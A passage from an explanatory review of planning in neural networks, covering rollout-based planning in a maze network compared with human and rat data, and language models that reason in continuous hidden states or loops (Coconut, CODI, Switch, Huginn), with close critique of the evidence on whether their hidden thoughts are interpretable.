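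The researchers also forced the network to perform up to 15 rollouts before it set off. Its route got shorter as it performed more of them. When they let the same updates run but set the result of each rollout to zero, the improvement was much smaller. Extra ticks were enough to improve a plan in the Sokoban network, whereas the improvement in this network depends mostly on the results of its rollouts.

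The timing of the rollouts mattered too. In the 2023 preprint, Jensen and colleagues report that the networks collected 7.54 rewards per episode with rollouts, 6.75 with the same number of rollouts at random times, and 6.54 when the team blocked rollouts. But these comparisons are not matched controls, because the networks had all trained with rollouts. A network trained without them might have learned to choose better immediately.

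The preprint also offers a mathematical account of how the hidden state should change:

Δh ∝ (R − b) · ∇_h log P(τ)

Here τ is the imagined path, P(τ) is the probability that the network would follow it, and ∇_h log P(τ) is the direction in which to move the hidden state to make the path more likely. R measures how good the path is, and b is a baseline. The hidden state therefore moves towards following a path that is better than the baseline and away from following one that is worse. Standard training methods use the same rule to adjust weights. The effect of R on the network's hidden state pointed partly in the predicted direction. For the first imagined move, the average cosine between the actual and predicted directions was 0.39. When the team gave the network false information about which move it had imagined, the cosine fell to −0.11.

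In principle, a large enough network with enough training would not need rollouts. Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size used fewer as training went on. Jensen and colleagues suspect that animals plan mainly because learning the right immediate response to every situation would take too much experience.

### Thinking times in people

Jensen and colleagues compared the networks with 94 people who played the same game online. They estimated how long each person thought before a move by correcting the response time for the delay from seeing the maze and pressing a key. They estimated this delay from separate episodes that displayed the best route.

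People thought for longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of each trip, and the networks used more rollouts in the same situations. The team then made the networks follow each person's moves and recorded how likely a rollout was at each new position. The table gives average correlations with thinking time on trips back to a known goal. The last value in it comes from the preprint.

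| Compared with a person's thinking time | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 |
| Network's probability of a rollout | 0.186 |
| The same, after removing the effect of distance | 0.070 |
| The same, after removing the effects of distance and step number | 0.026 |

These correlations are all above chance, but small. A correlation of 0.186 accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in thinking times, and distance alone predicts them better. Most of the agreement therefore comes from two simple patterns: both people and the network think more when far from the goal and at the start. Response times are noisy, which limits how high any such correlation could be. The network helps explain why these patterns are useful, but it predicts very little about when people think longer in one position than in another at the same distance and step.

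### Replay in the rat hippocampus

Many neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat stands still, these neurons sometimes fire in a rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay. Jensen and colleagues suggest that replay works like a rollout, where the hippocampus acts as the world model and the prefrontal cortex acts as the recurrent network that receives the result.

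They tested this on recordings that Widloski and Foster published in 2022, from three rats over 37 sessions, with 187 to 333 neurons recorded at once. The rats alternated between a "home" location, which stayed the same within a session, and an "away" location, which they could not know in advance. The walls changed between sessions.

Replays crossed walls less often, and passed through the home location more often, than expected by chance. The team called a replay successful if it reached home without crossing a wall. Before trips home, the rat's next move matched the first move of a successful replay 62% of the time, compared with 40% for unsuccessful ones. Before trips to an away location, the difference was not significant, as expected if the rat had no known goal to plan for.

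This might only mean that rats replay the right path when they already intend to take it. To test this, Jensen and colleagues looked at trips home with at least three replays before the rat moved. If each replay improves the plan, later ones should be more successful. The third replay was clearly more successful than the first (p = 0.009), but the evidence that the second was more successful than the first was weaker (p = 0.068).

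Even this result has another possible explanation. If rats tend to stop replaying after a success, a series of three replays will usually begin with failures. The team removed this bias in the networks by drawing a second, unused rollout each time and measuring its success instead, but they could not do the same with rats. They argue that the bias is less likely in rats because the animals had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway. This delay may also explain why the rats, unlike people, did not wait longer when the goal was further away.

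Neuroscientists disagree about whether replay is planning. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a review, describes evidence that replay can predict where a rat goes next, but also a study in which replay was unrelated to the next choice. In that study, replay favoured previously rewarded places and places the rat had not visited recently. The preprint suggests that such results could be reconciled if bad replays make a path less likely, because the overall relation between replay and behaviour could then be positive, negative or close to zero. This is plausible, but it does not explain why replay would favour places not visited recently.

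Replay may have more than one function. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible paths more strongly when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, extended an earlier theory of replay to planning how to explore, which could give an animal a reason to replay places it knows little about.

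### What the designers built in

Unlike the tiny networks fitted to individual animals and people, this one was not trained on anyone's choices or thinking times. According to the preprint, the team also fixed its settings before analysing the human data. They chose how long a rollout takes so that the network would use rollouts regularly, then set the length of the human episodes to allow about as many moves as the network had. Even so, some of the matches between the network and the data follow from the design.

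| Match | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Imagined paths start at the current location, while the animal or network is still | Built in |
| More thinking far from the goal and at the start of a trip | Learned from rewards, with no fitting to people |
| Paths avoid walls and favour the goal | Expected from the trained network, and already known in rats |
| The next move agrees more often with successful paths | Found in the network, then tested in rats |
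| Later replays are more successful | Predicted by the theory, then tested in rats |

The second, fourth and fifth rows are therefore the best evidence for the model. Even the rat predictions were about recordings that already existed, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

The most obvious objection is that the researchers built in the ability they wanted to explain. They decided that thinking would consist of rollouts, limited their length and chose what the network would receive afterwards. The program, not the network, turned each imagined location into an observation. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that they did not model the neural activity that would produce a rollout. The network learned when to use rollouts and how to respond to them, so the model explains those two abilities better than it explains imagination itself. Planning can also emerge without built-in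 rollouts, as Bush and colleagues found in the Sokoban network.

The network also learned differently from people. It needed millions of episodes, while people played well after brief instructions and a demonstration. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people already know how to plan in general and only need to learn the rules of the new maze. Their network had to learn both from scratch.

The built-in rollouts make the network's thinking easy to follow, because each one is a list of moves that a researcher can read without decoding the hidden state. However, the list does not show how strongly the network will respond.

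### Planning without rollouts

Other kinds of planning might produce similar thinking times. Jensen and colleagues say in the preprint that they also tried steps from more advanced search methods, and that these could also improve the network's decisions. They do not test these methods against rollouts in their main comparisons with people, so the correlations are not evidence that people imagine one path at a time.

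Jensen has since helped develop a quite different theory. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that separate groups of prefrontal neurons can represent separate future moments. In their model, the connections between these groups contain the structure of the environment, such as which places are next to each other. Activity then settles into an attractor that represents a whole future path at once. Recurrent networks they trained on difficult planning tasks developed the same arrangement without a rollout mechanism. This arrangement resembles the Sokoban network's map of future pushes, but also represents when each step will happen.

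A reviewer of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* objected that this model also receives too much help. Its inputs specify the reward at each future time and place, and the reviewer suspected that working out those inputs was already most of the planning.

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) also departs from step-by-step simulation. In the paper's model, the brain infers a sequence of actions from its goals and what it senses. The model reproduces recordings from monkeys in which the frontal cortex represents several steps of a sequence at once.

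These newer papers propose alternatives to the rollout theory but do not directly test it, and both kinds of planning could occur in the same brain. The hippocampus might try out single paths while prefrontal cortex holds the whole plan. The rollout theory predicts that, right after a replay, prefrontal activity should shift towards the replayed path if the path was better than expected and away from it if it was worse. An attractor model does not have to predict this shift. Jensen and colleagues suggest looking for it by recording from both regions at once.

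## Coconut and CODI: language models that reason without words

The maze network received the results of its thinking as a list of imagined moves, which a researcher could read. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to reason in continuous thoughts instead of words. This method adds a loop like Elman's to a transformer. As with his tree of words, a pattern in the state may have no effect on the output.

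### How a continuous thought works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known design, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). A language model turns each token x into a vector, e(x), before its first layer. Instead of adding the vector of a newly chosen token to its input, Coconut adds the one that its last layer has just produced:

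z_(k+1) = F(e(x_1), …, e(x_n), z_1, …, z_k)

Here x_1 to x_n are the tokens of the question, z_1 to z_k are the thoughts so far, and F gives the last layer's vector at the final position. After a fixed number of thoughts, six in the main experiments, a marker switches the model back to words for its answer. Hao and colleagues also tried using a classifier to determine when to stop, but it worked about equally well, so they kept the fixed number.

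Elman's context units held only the latest state, whereas attention lets Coconut use all its earlier thoughts as well.

### Two ways to train it

Nobody knows what a correct thought looks like, so Hao and colleagues start with written reasoning and replace it with thoughts in stages. In one of their problems, John's grass grows half an inch a month. When it reaches 4 inches, he cuts it to 2, and each cut costs $100. The question is how much he pays in a year. If two thoughts replace each written step, training goes as follows.

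| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Steps still in words |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| Last | 6 | None |

Training penalises errors only in the remaining words and the answer, so a thought doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaced, as long as it helps with what follows. The stages are essential. Trained with them, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, solved 34.1% of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test. When trained only on the last stage, it solved 14.4%, no better than a model trained to answer immediately (16.5%).

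Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. As the teacher, it reads the question and the correct written reasoning. As the student, it reads the question and produces six continuous thoughts. Both then reach the phrase "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden vectors at the colon towards the teacher's, in every layer:

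total error = α · (teacher's error) + β · (student's error) + γ · (distance between their vectors at the colon)

Without the distance term, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also had to delete the last step of the written reasoning, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. When they left that step in, accuracy was 31.7%. CODI passes each thought through a small extra network before feeding it back, but this made little difference.

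With GPT-2, CODI nearly matched the 44.1% accuracy of written reasoning and was 2.7 times as fast, or 5.9 times as fast when the written reasoning used full sentences. With a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, CODI reached 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning. Coconut and CODI both depend on written reasoning during training.

### Search and sums in the hidden states

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a logic test they designed. In a typical question, the model is given facts such as "Tom is a terpus", "every terpus is a brimpus" and "every brimpus is a lempus", mixed with many distracting ones, and must decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The facts form a graph, and the model has to find a path through it. GPT-2 scored 76.7% when answering directly and 77.5% with written reasoning, while Coconut scored 97.0%.

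Their explanation was that a model that reasons in writing commits to one link at a time and can reach a dead end, while a continuous thought can hold several candidates at once. If the codes for two concepts were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.5, 0.5) would represent both. The model could then search the graph breadth-first, examining everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on.

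To look for this, the researchers interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words and recorded the probability of each concept. In one problem, "lempus" had the highest probability after the first thought, at 0.33. After the second, "rorpus" had the highest, at 0.87, although the path to it went through "grimpus", so the model had not simply followed the concept it first rated most probable. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

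Shen and colleagues found CODI's thoughts easier to interpret. For each thought, they listed the five words or numbers whose vectors in the model were closest to it. In problems that CODI answered correctly, these lists contained the right intermediate results 97.1% of the time when there was one result to find, 83.9% when there were two and 75.0% when there were three. This suggested that CODI used its thoughts as a scratchpad for intermediate results. The thoughts probably held more than these numbers, because a GPT-2 trained to write out only the intermediate results scored 34.0%, well below CODI.

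### The same training without the loop

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested both claims against matched controls. The most important control went through Coconut's staged training but had pause tokens in place of the thoughts. A pause token has a learned vector that is the same for every problem. The model can still compute at those positions, but it processes them in parallel, and none receives the last layer's output from the position before it. The team also trained a version of Coconut that kept the loop but mixed up the order of the training stages. They then removed the thoughts or pauses from the trained models.

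| GPT-2 small | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Pause tokens, same stages | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, stages mixed up | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Written reasoning | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |

On ProsQA, Coconut did just as well without its thoughts, and the pause model did almost as well. The staged training must therefore account for most of the high score. Hao and colleagues had run a similar control, which scored 96.6% compared with Coconut's 97.0%. They said that computing capacity might not be the bottleneck on this task, but still presented search as the reason for Coconut's success.

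Arithmetic is different, because removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's accuracy by 28 points, to 7.7%. That is less than half of what Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 scored when trained to answer directly, so part of the fall must come from running the model under conditions that were absent from its training. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, removing the pauses lowered the control's accuracy even more (from 26.8% to 3.9%) than removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's (from 33.2% to 12.1%), so a large fall isn't specific to recurrence. The difference between the intact models is a fairer measure of what the loop adds. It is about 9 points for GPT-2 and 6 for Llama, and Hao and colleagues' own control gives 10. This is good evidence that feedback helps these small models with arithmetic.

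The model with mixed-up stages scored higher without its thoughts. It had probably learned to fall back on written reasoning, since its score of 39.1% is close to that of the model that writes out its steps.

### Why a pattern in a control is not a mechanism

Aswal and colleagues then looked for the signs of search and a scratchpad in all these models. On ProsQA, the pause model showed the same growing preference as Coconut for concepts on the correct path, although it had no loop. The GPT-2 with mixed-up stages had the loop but showed the opposite trend. On arithmetic, the pause model's hidden states contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's. When the researchers forced it to produce thoughts, even a model trained only on written reasoning alternated between numbers and other tokens somewhat as CODI does. In every model, the match between the order of thoughts and the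 order of steps faded quickly.

How much a pattern supports a mechanism depends on how often it would appear without that mechanism:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(pattern | mechanism) / P(pattern | no mechanism)

Suppose we start with even odds that Coconut's loop carries out a search, and that a search would produce the pattern 90% of the time. If models without the loop show the pattern 10% of the time, seeing it raises the odds to 9 to 1. If they also show it 90% of the time, the odds stay even. Tony Plate made the same objection to Elman's tree of words, which might have appeared in an untrained network too.

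Despite the controls, Coconut could still be searching through its loop while the pause model reaches similar states in another way. Testing this requires an intervention, so Aswal and colleagues ran the models on one problem while pasting in hidden vectors from a run on another. On ProsQA, pasting in the vectors from the question brought back the other problem's answer, but pasting in the thoughts had no such effect. On arithmetic, pasting in all six thoughts largely restored the other answer in GPT-2 with either Coconut or CODI. In Llama, this worked with CODI but not with Coconut.

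They also amplified the part of each thought to which the answer was most sensitive, by up to 100 times. This changed some of GPT-2's answers even on ProsQA, so they argue that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. That is fair, but such extreme values are far outside what the model normally produces, so the test shows only that the thoughts can affect the answer, not that they usually do. They advise treating continuous thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

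### When the thoughts are readable

Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached a similar conclusion about the logic tasks in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) by stopping Coconut and CODI early. On ProsQA and a related test, the models rarely needed any of their thoughts to settle on an answer, while models with written reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. They also reinterpret the evidence for search, arguing that the concept that leads after the first thought is usually the final answer already, which leaves little to search for. They cite work by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues in which models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts performed breadth-first search on ProsQA, while fine-tuned language models did not. The search that Hao and colleagues proposed is therefore possible, but pretrained models seem to find an easier way to solve the task.

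To separate the effects of training and thinking, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, after continuous thoughts, or after written reasoning. On the logic tasks, using continuous thoughts instead of answering directly changed scores by at most 0.4 points.

| Model | Gain from thoughts over direct answers | Gain from writing over thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 points | 19.2 points |
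| Coconut, Llama 1B | 0.9 points | 29.3 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 5.9 points | 3.5 points |
| CODI, Llama 1B | −2.4 points | 19.9 points |

Only one of the four models clearly benefited from its thoughts. This seems to conflict with Aswal and colleagues' comparison, in which the loop added 9 points. One possible reason is that learning three modes at once weakened the continuous one. In all four cases, written reasoning led continuous reasoning by more than it did when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a separate model for each. For CODI with Llama, the lead was 3.4 points with separate training and 19.9 with joint training.

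Dilgren and Wiegreffe are more optimistic about reading the models' thoughts in arithmetic, where stopping the models early did change the answers. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The numbers closest to three of Coconut's thoughts were 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and their sum. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program to look for complete solutions of this kind among the ten closest tokens for each thought. When solutions could also use numbers from the question, the program found a correct one in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, but in only 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. As a check against chance matches, it also looked for solutions borrowed from unrelated problems, and found them 2% to 8% of the time.

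Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. In GPT-2 with Coconut, they could verify a full chain for 67% of correct answers when every check had to succeed, and for 93% when one check in three was enough. This shows that the thoughts respond to the right numbers, but not that the answer depends on the thoughts, which they don't claim. They also warn that the thoughts may be readable only because both methods train on written reasoning, so models that learn to think in vectors during pretraining could be much harder to read.

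An experiment by Cywiński and colleagues gives stronger evidence that CODI uses its thoughts as a scratchpad. In three-step problems, the third and fifth thoughts stored the first two results, and replacing hidden states showed that the model needed those results. A readable pattern can therefore be part of the mechanism, but researchers have to check this in each case.

### Editing the thoughts

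In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more confident that continuous thoughts are faithful and steerable versions of written steps. They intervened on the thoughts in several ways, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% |
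| Nudge an early thought to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Swap in all the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Swap in the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Small edits to one thought changed more answers than removing every thought, so researchers can influence the answer by editing an early thought. But the edits were calculated from the answer itself, so they could be effective whether or not the model normally uses the direction in which they change the thought. The main comparison also doesn't include a random edit of the same size.

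The swaps are harder to reconcile with the team's conclusion. If the thoughts contained a plan for solving a problem, swapping in thoughts from another problem should badly mislead the model, as swapping in written reasoning did. Chang and colleagues argue that some of the plan carries over, because the probabilities moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, but the final answer hardly ever changed.

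Using these findings to adjust thoughts while the models worked, without retraining, raised scores on mathematical tests by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The gains were consistent across models, but 0.4 points on GSM8K is only about five of its 1,319 problems.

Thoughts may also differ in importance. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and CODI in models of up to 4 billion parameters. According to Aswal and colleagues, it finds that some steps have more influence than others.

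### Switch and the random vector

In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined continuous thoughts with written reasoning. Their model, Switch, is based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning but can produce a marker that starts a short block of continuous thoughts, and another that ends it. The team trained it to place the markers where the original model's predictions were uncertain, then gradually replaced the text between them with continuous thoughts, in stages. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This last step adjusted the model through its text and markers, so the staged training is still the main influence on its continuous thoughts.

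Yang and colleagues tested whether the thoughts matter by changing the vectors that Switch fed back on problems it had solved with at least one block of thoughts.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Its own hidden state | 100% | – |
| A vector of zeros | 33.3% | −66.7 points |
| A random vector of the same size | 90.5% | −9.5 points |
| No thoughts at all | 81.0% | −19.0 points |

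They conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state, because arbitrary vectors cannot replace it. The results with random vectors suggest almost the opposite. A random vector keeps the size of the thought but almost nothing of its direction, which would hold the content. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, so for vectors of 4,096 numbers it is about 0.016, where 0 means no resemblance. If the model needed the content of its thoughts, random vectors should have been nearly as harmful as zeros.

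A vector of zeros also removes the content, but it has zero magnitude and the model never received such an input in training, which probably explains the extra damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that a random vector does less harm because it preserves the "local geometry", but this implies that something other than the content is enough for most answers.

Even the 9.5 points may overstate the importance of the content. The test includes only problems that the unmodified model got right, so a disturbance could only lower the score. The percentages also fit a sample of 21 problems, with 7, 19 and 17 correct answers in the three altered conditions. The difference between random vectors and no thoughts would then be two problems. Switch also writes well over a thousand tokens per problem, which gives it plenty of room to recover from a bad thought.

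The experiment does show that what the model receives at these positions can affect the answer. The team could test whether the content matters by inserting a real thought from another problem, which would have a normal size and a typical direction but contain the wrong information.

The thoughts contain some relevant information. In a trigonometry problem, the words closest to the first thought included "inverse", "arc" and "angle". But from the first thought onwards, the model's most likely next token was the marker that ends the block. Yang and colleagues had to force it to continue for four steps. They conclude that the useful computation happens in a single step, as the model enters the block, which would mean that Switch uses its loop very little.

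### Accuracy and cost at 8 billion parameters

*On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) reviews Coconut and similar designs. In a comment on the review, nostalgebraist asked whether hidden reasoning beats an ordinary transformer that uses the same amount of computation, and whether it replaces written reasoning or adds to it. The papers had not answered either question. Yang and colleagues' comparison gives a partial answer. They trained every method on the same base model and data, then tested each one on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500.

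| Method, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | Visible tokens | GSM8K | Visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 11.3% | 14 | 28.4% | 12 |
| Coconut | 46.6% | 10 | 76.1% | 10 |
| CODI | 48.3% | 10 | 76.4% | 10 |
| Switch | 79.3% | 1,721 | 89.2% | 1,608 |
| Written reasoning | 80.6% | 2,079 | 88.6% | 1,819 |

Coconut and CODI need far less computation than written reasoning but are much less accurate, especially on the harder problems. CODI had almost matched written reasoning in GPT-2, but it did not in this larger model. Hao and colleagues had already found that Coconut's advantage over direct answers fell from 5.7 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 1.4 points in one with 8 billion. They suggested that larger models are harder to convert to reasoning without words because they have had much more training on language.

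Switch is about as accurate as written reasoning and uses 12% to 17% fewer visible tokens. When it uses continuous thoughts, they add only six or seven hidden steps per problem, so most of its reasoning is still in words. The small differences in accuracy mean little, because another run of the same training reached only 72.6% on MATH-500 and used 1,919 tokens. Results vary even more between research groups. Chang and colleagues also trained Coconut and CODI on Qwen3-8B, but report GSM8K scores of 50.4% for Coconut and 62.1% for CODI.

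Continuous thoughts have other drawbacks that a token count doesn't capture. Training has to compute them one after another, like the steps of an LSTM. Shen and colleagues point out that CODI generates the same thoughts each time it is given the same question, so it cannot produce several different lines of reasoning and choose the most common answer, as a model that writes its reasoning can.

It is unclear how much of Coconut's 76.1% comes from its loop. Yang and colleagues also trained a model by removing its written steps in stages without adding thoughts to replace them, and it reached 60.4%. Some of the 16-point difference could come from Coconut's extra positions to compute in, which pause tokens also provide. Their model with pause tokens reached only 33.7%, but apparently without the staged training that made pause tokens competitive in GPT-2. A Qwen3-8B model trained in stages with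 pause tokens would be the missing control.

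## Looped language models: from Huginn to GPT-6 Astra

Coconut and CODI add a loop to a pretrained language model. A looped language model is trained with one from the start, and passes its hidden vectors through the same layers several times before it chooses each word. This lets it do more computation per word without more parameters. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warned that models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining could be much harder to interpret than Coconut, and looped models test that warning. The issue drew public attention in September 2026, when press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might be a looped model.

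### Huginn's repeated block

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They called it Huginn, after a raven in Norse mythology whose name means "thought". Two opening layers turn the text into vectors. A block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two closing layers turn the result into a probability for each possible next token. With r loops, the calculation is

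e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_(i-1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

Here x is the text, P is the opening layers, R is the repeated block and C is the closing layers. The state s has one vector for every position in the text and starts as random numbers. With r loops, a vector passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. For 32 loops that is 132 layers, although the model has only eight different ones.

The block receives the input e again on every pass. A loop whose state is a single number shows why this helps. Suppose each update averages the old state and the input, and the input is 8. From a start of 0, the state goes to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. From a start of 20, it goes to 14, 11, 9.5 and 8.75. Either way it approaches 8, a fixed point that depends on the input and not on the start. If each update only halved the state, without using the input, the state would approach 0 for every question. Huginn's block is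 far more complicated, but when Geiping and colleagues started it from different random states, the states followed similar paths.

The number of loops in this design can vary. During training, the team drew it at random for each small batch of text, with an average of about 32, usually somewhat fewer and occasionally many more. To save memory, they sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops, much as researchers shorten backpropagation through time on long texts. The opening layers still received a signal, because every loop uses their output.

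Two earlier training runs failed. In one, the hidden vectors became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. The team fixed these problems by changing how the layers rescale their vectors and by making smaller adjustments to the weights.

### What more loops improve

The successful run used about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. The table shows the model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score 25%.

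| Loops | Science facts (SciQ) | Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

Scores on simple recall peaked by 16 loops, while scores on the harder questions were still improving at 32. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, Huginn wrote out its reasoning and scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32.

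The number of useful loops also depended on how much context the model was given. On ARC-Challenge, the model stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when it was given only the question. With one worked example it kept improving until about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples until about 32. Extra loops seem to help the model use the information in its context.

As a control, the team trained the same architecture on 180 billion tokens with a single pass through the block. It scored 1.8% on GSM8K, while Huginn at the same point in training scored 9.0% with 32 loops. The two models had the same parameter count and training data, but Huginn did far more computing. The comparison therefore shows that Huginn uses its loop, but not that a loop is better than the same number of ordinary layers. Huginn also hardly improved between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens when run with only one loop, so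 what it learned in that time helped only when the block ran repeatedly.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop is a full pass through the block, so the time per word grows with the number of loops. In a standard implementation the memory for attention grows too, because the model stores results for every layer on every loop. Geiping and colleagues found ways to reduce both. Huginn could keep results for only four loops, overwriting the oldest, without doing worse on a test of conversation. It could also stop as soon as another loop hardly changed its predicted probabilities, which lowered its conversation score only from 5.63 to 5.56. With this rule, it used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. The rule measures how soon a prediction settles, which evidently differs from how much calculation a question requires.

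### Depth without more parameters

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that Huginn lacked. It compares looped models with one set of ordinary models that have the same number of parameters and another that use the same amount of computation.

One task was to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. An ordinary model with one layer never got the answer right. A model that ran a single layer 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, and an ordinary model with 12 different layers was always right. Adding many numbers evidently takes several steps, but the steps can all use the same weights.

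The team then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The largest had 24 layers and about 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Facts from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 24 layers | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |

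The simple reasoning tests include following a chain of assignments, such as finding d when a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b. The looped model did better than the 24-layer model on these tests and on the maths problems, despite having half as many layers. On recalling facts, looping gave only about a third of the improvement that 12 extra layers gave. The looped model was also worse at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that a model needs separate parameters to store facts, but can use the same parameters repeatedly for the steps of a calculation. Huginn's results on OpenBookQA, a science test, fit this pattern. It scored 8 points below OLMo-2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, but only about 4 points below when both models received the relevant fact with the question.

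Saunshi and colleagues leave open why looping favours reasoning. The advantage on maths problems also had limits, since a model with only four layers, run six times, scored 24.8%. The returns diminish as well. If D is the number of layers a vector passes through, counting repeats, accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = α log D + β

where α and β are constants for each kind of task. Each doubling of depth therefore adds about the same number of points, and going from 16 loops to 32 costs eight times as many extra loops as going from 2 to 4 for about the same gain.

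### Simulating a chain of thought

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that looped transformers can, in principle, simulate a chain of thought. Suppose an ordinary transformer reads a question of n tokens and writes m tokens of reasoning, always choosing the most probable next token. Then some looped transformer can produce the same result in m loops. It needs a few more layers and attention heads than the original, however long the reasoning is. It also needs m blank tokens after the question and slightly wider vectors, with the extra width growing in proportion to log(n + m).

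The looped model keeps its steps in the blanks. If the question is 3 + 4 + 5, the ordinary model would write "7" and then "12".

| After loop | First blank | Second blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | Empty |
| 1 | 7 | Empty |
| 2 | 7 | 12 |

In the first loop, the model computes the token that the ordinary model would have written first. Attention moves this result one position to the right, into the first blank, and the feedforward part of a layer converts it to the vector that normally represents that token as input. A counter at every position tracks the loops and stops the other positions from changing. In the second loop, the first blank functions as if "7" were written there.

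A model built this way would not show its reasoning in its output, but a researcher could read every step from its blanks. The theorem only guarantees that suitable weights exist. Training may find quite different ones, as it did for many of the networks that could have learned to combine words systematically. The construction also needs one loop per token, so Huginn's 32 loops would replace 32 tokens, perhaps a sentence or two, whereas Switch generated well over a thousand tokens per problem.

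A looped model can need far fewer loops if the problem splits into parts. Saunshi and colleagues proved that one layer can combine n rearrangements of a set of objects in about log₂ n loops. It combines them in pairs, like the transformer that computes parity, so 64 swaps take six loops. Merrill and colleagues found this kind of tracking hard for ordinary transformers. But the number of loops still has to grow with the length of the text, so a model that always runs the same number would also fail on long enough texts.

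### Reading the state between loops

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden steps in Huginn. They gave it small problems, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer immediately. With 16 loops, it got 19% of them right.

To see what the state contained, they turned it into words in two ways. The logit lens lists the closest words in the model's vocabulary, as with CODI's thoughts. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's final layers. The table lists some of the top results from two points in the repeated block.

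| State taken after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the block | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Fourth layer of the block | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1" |
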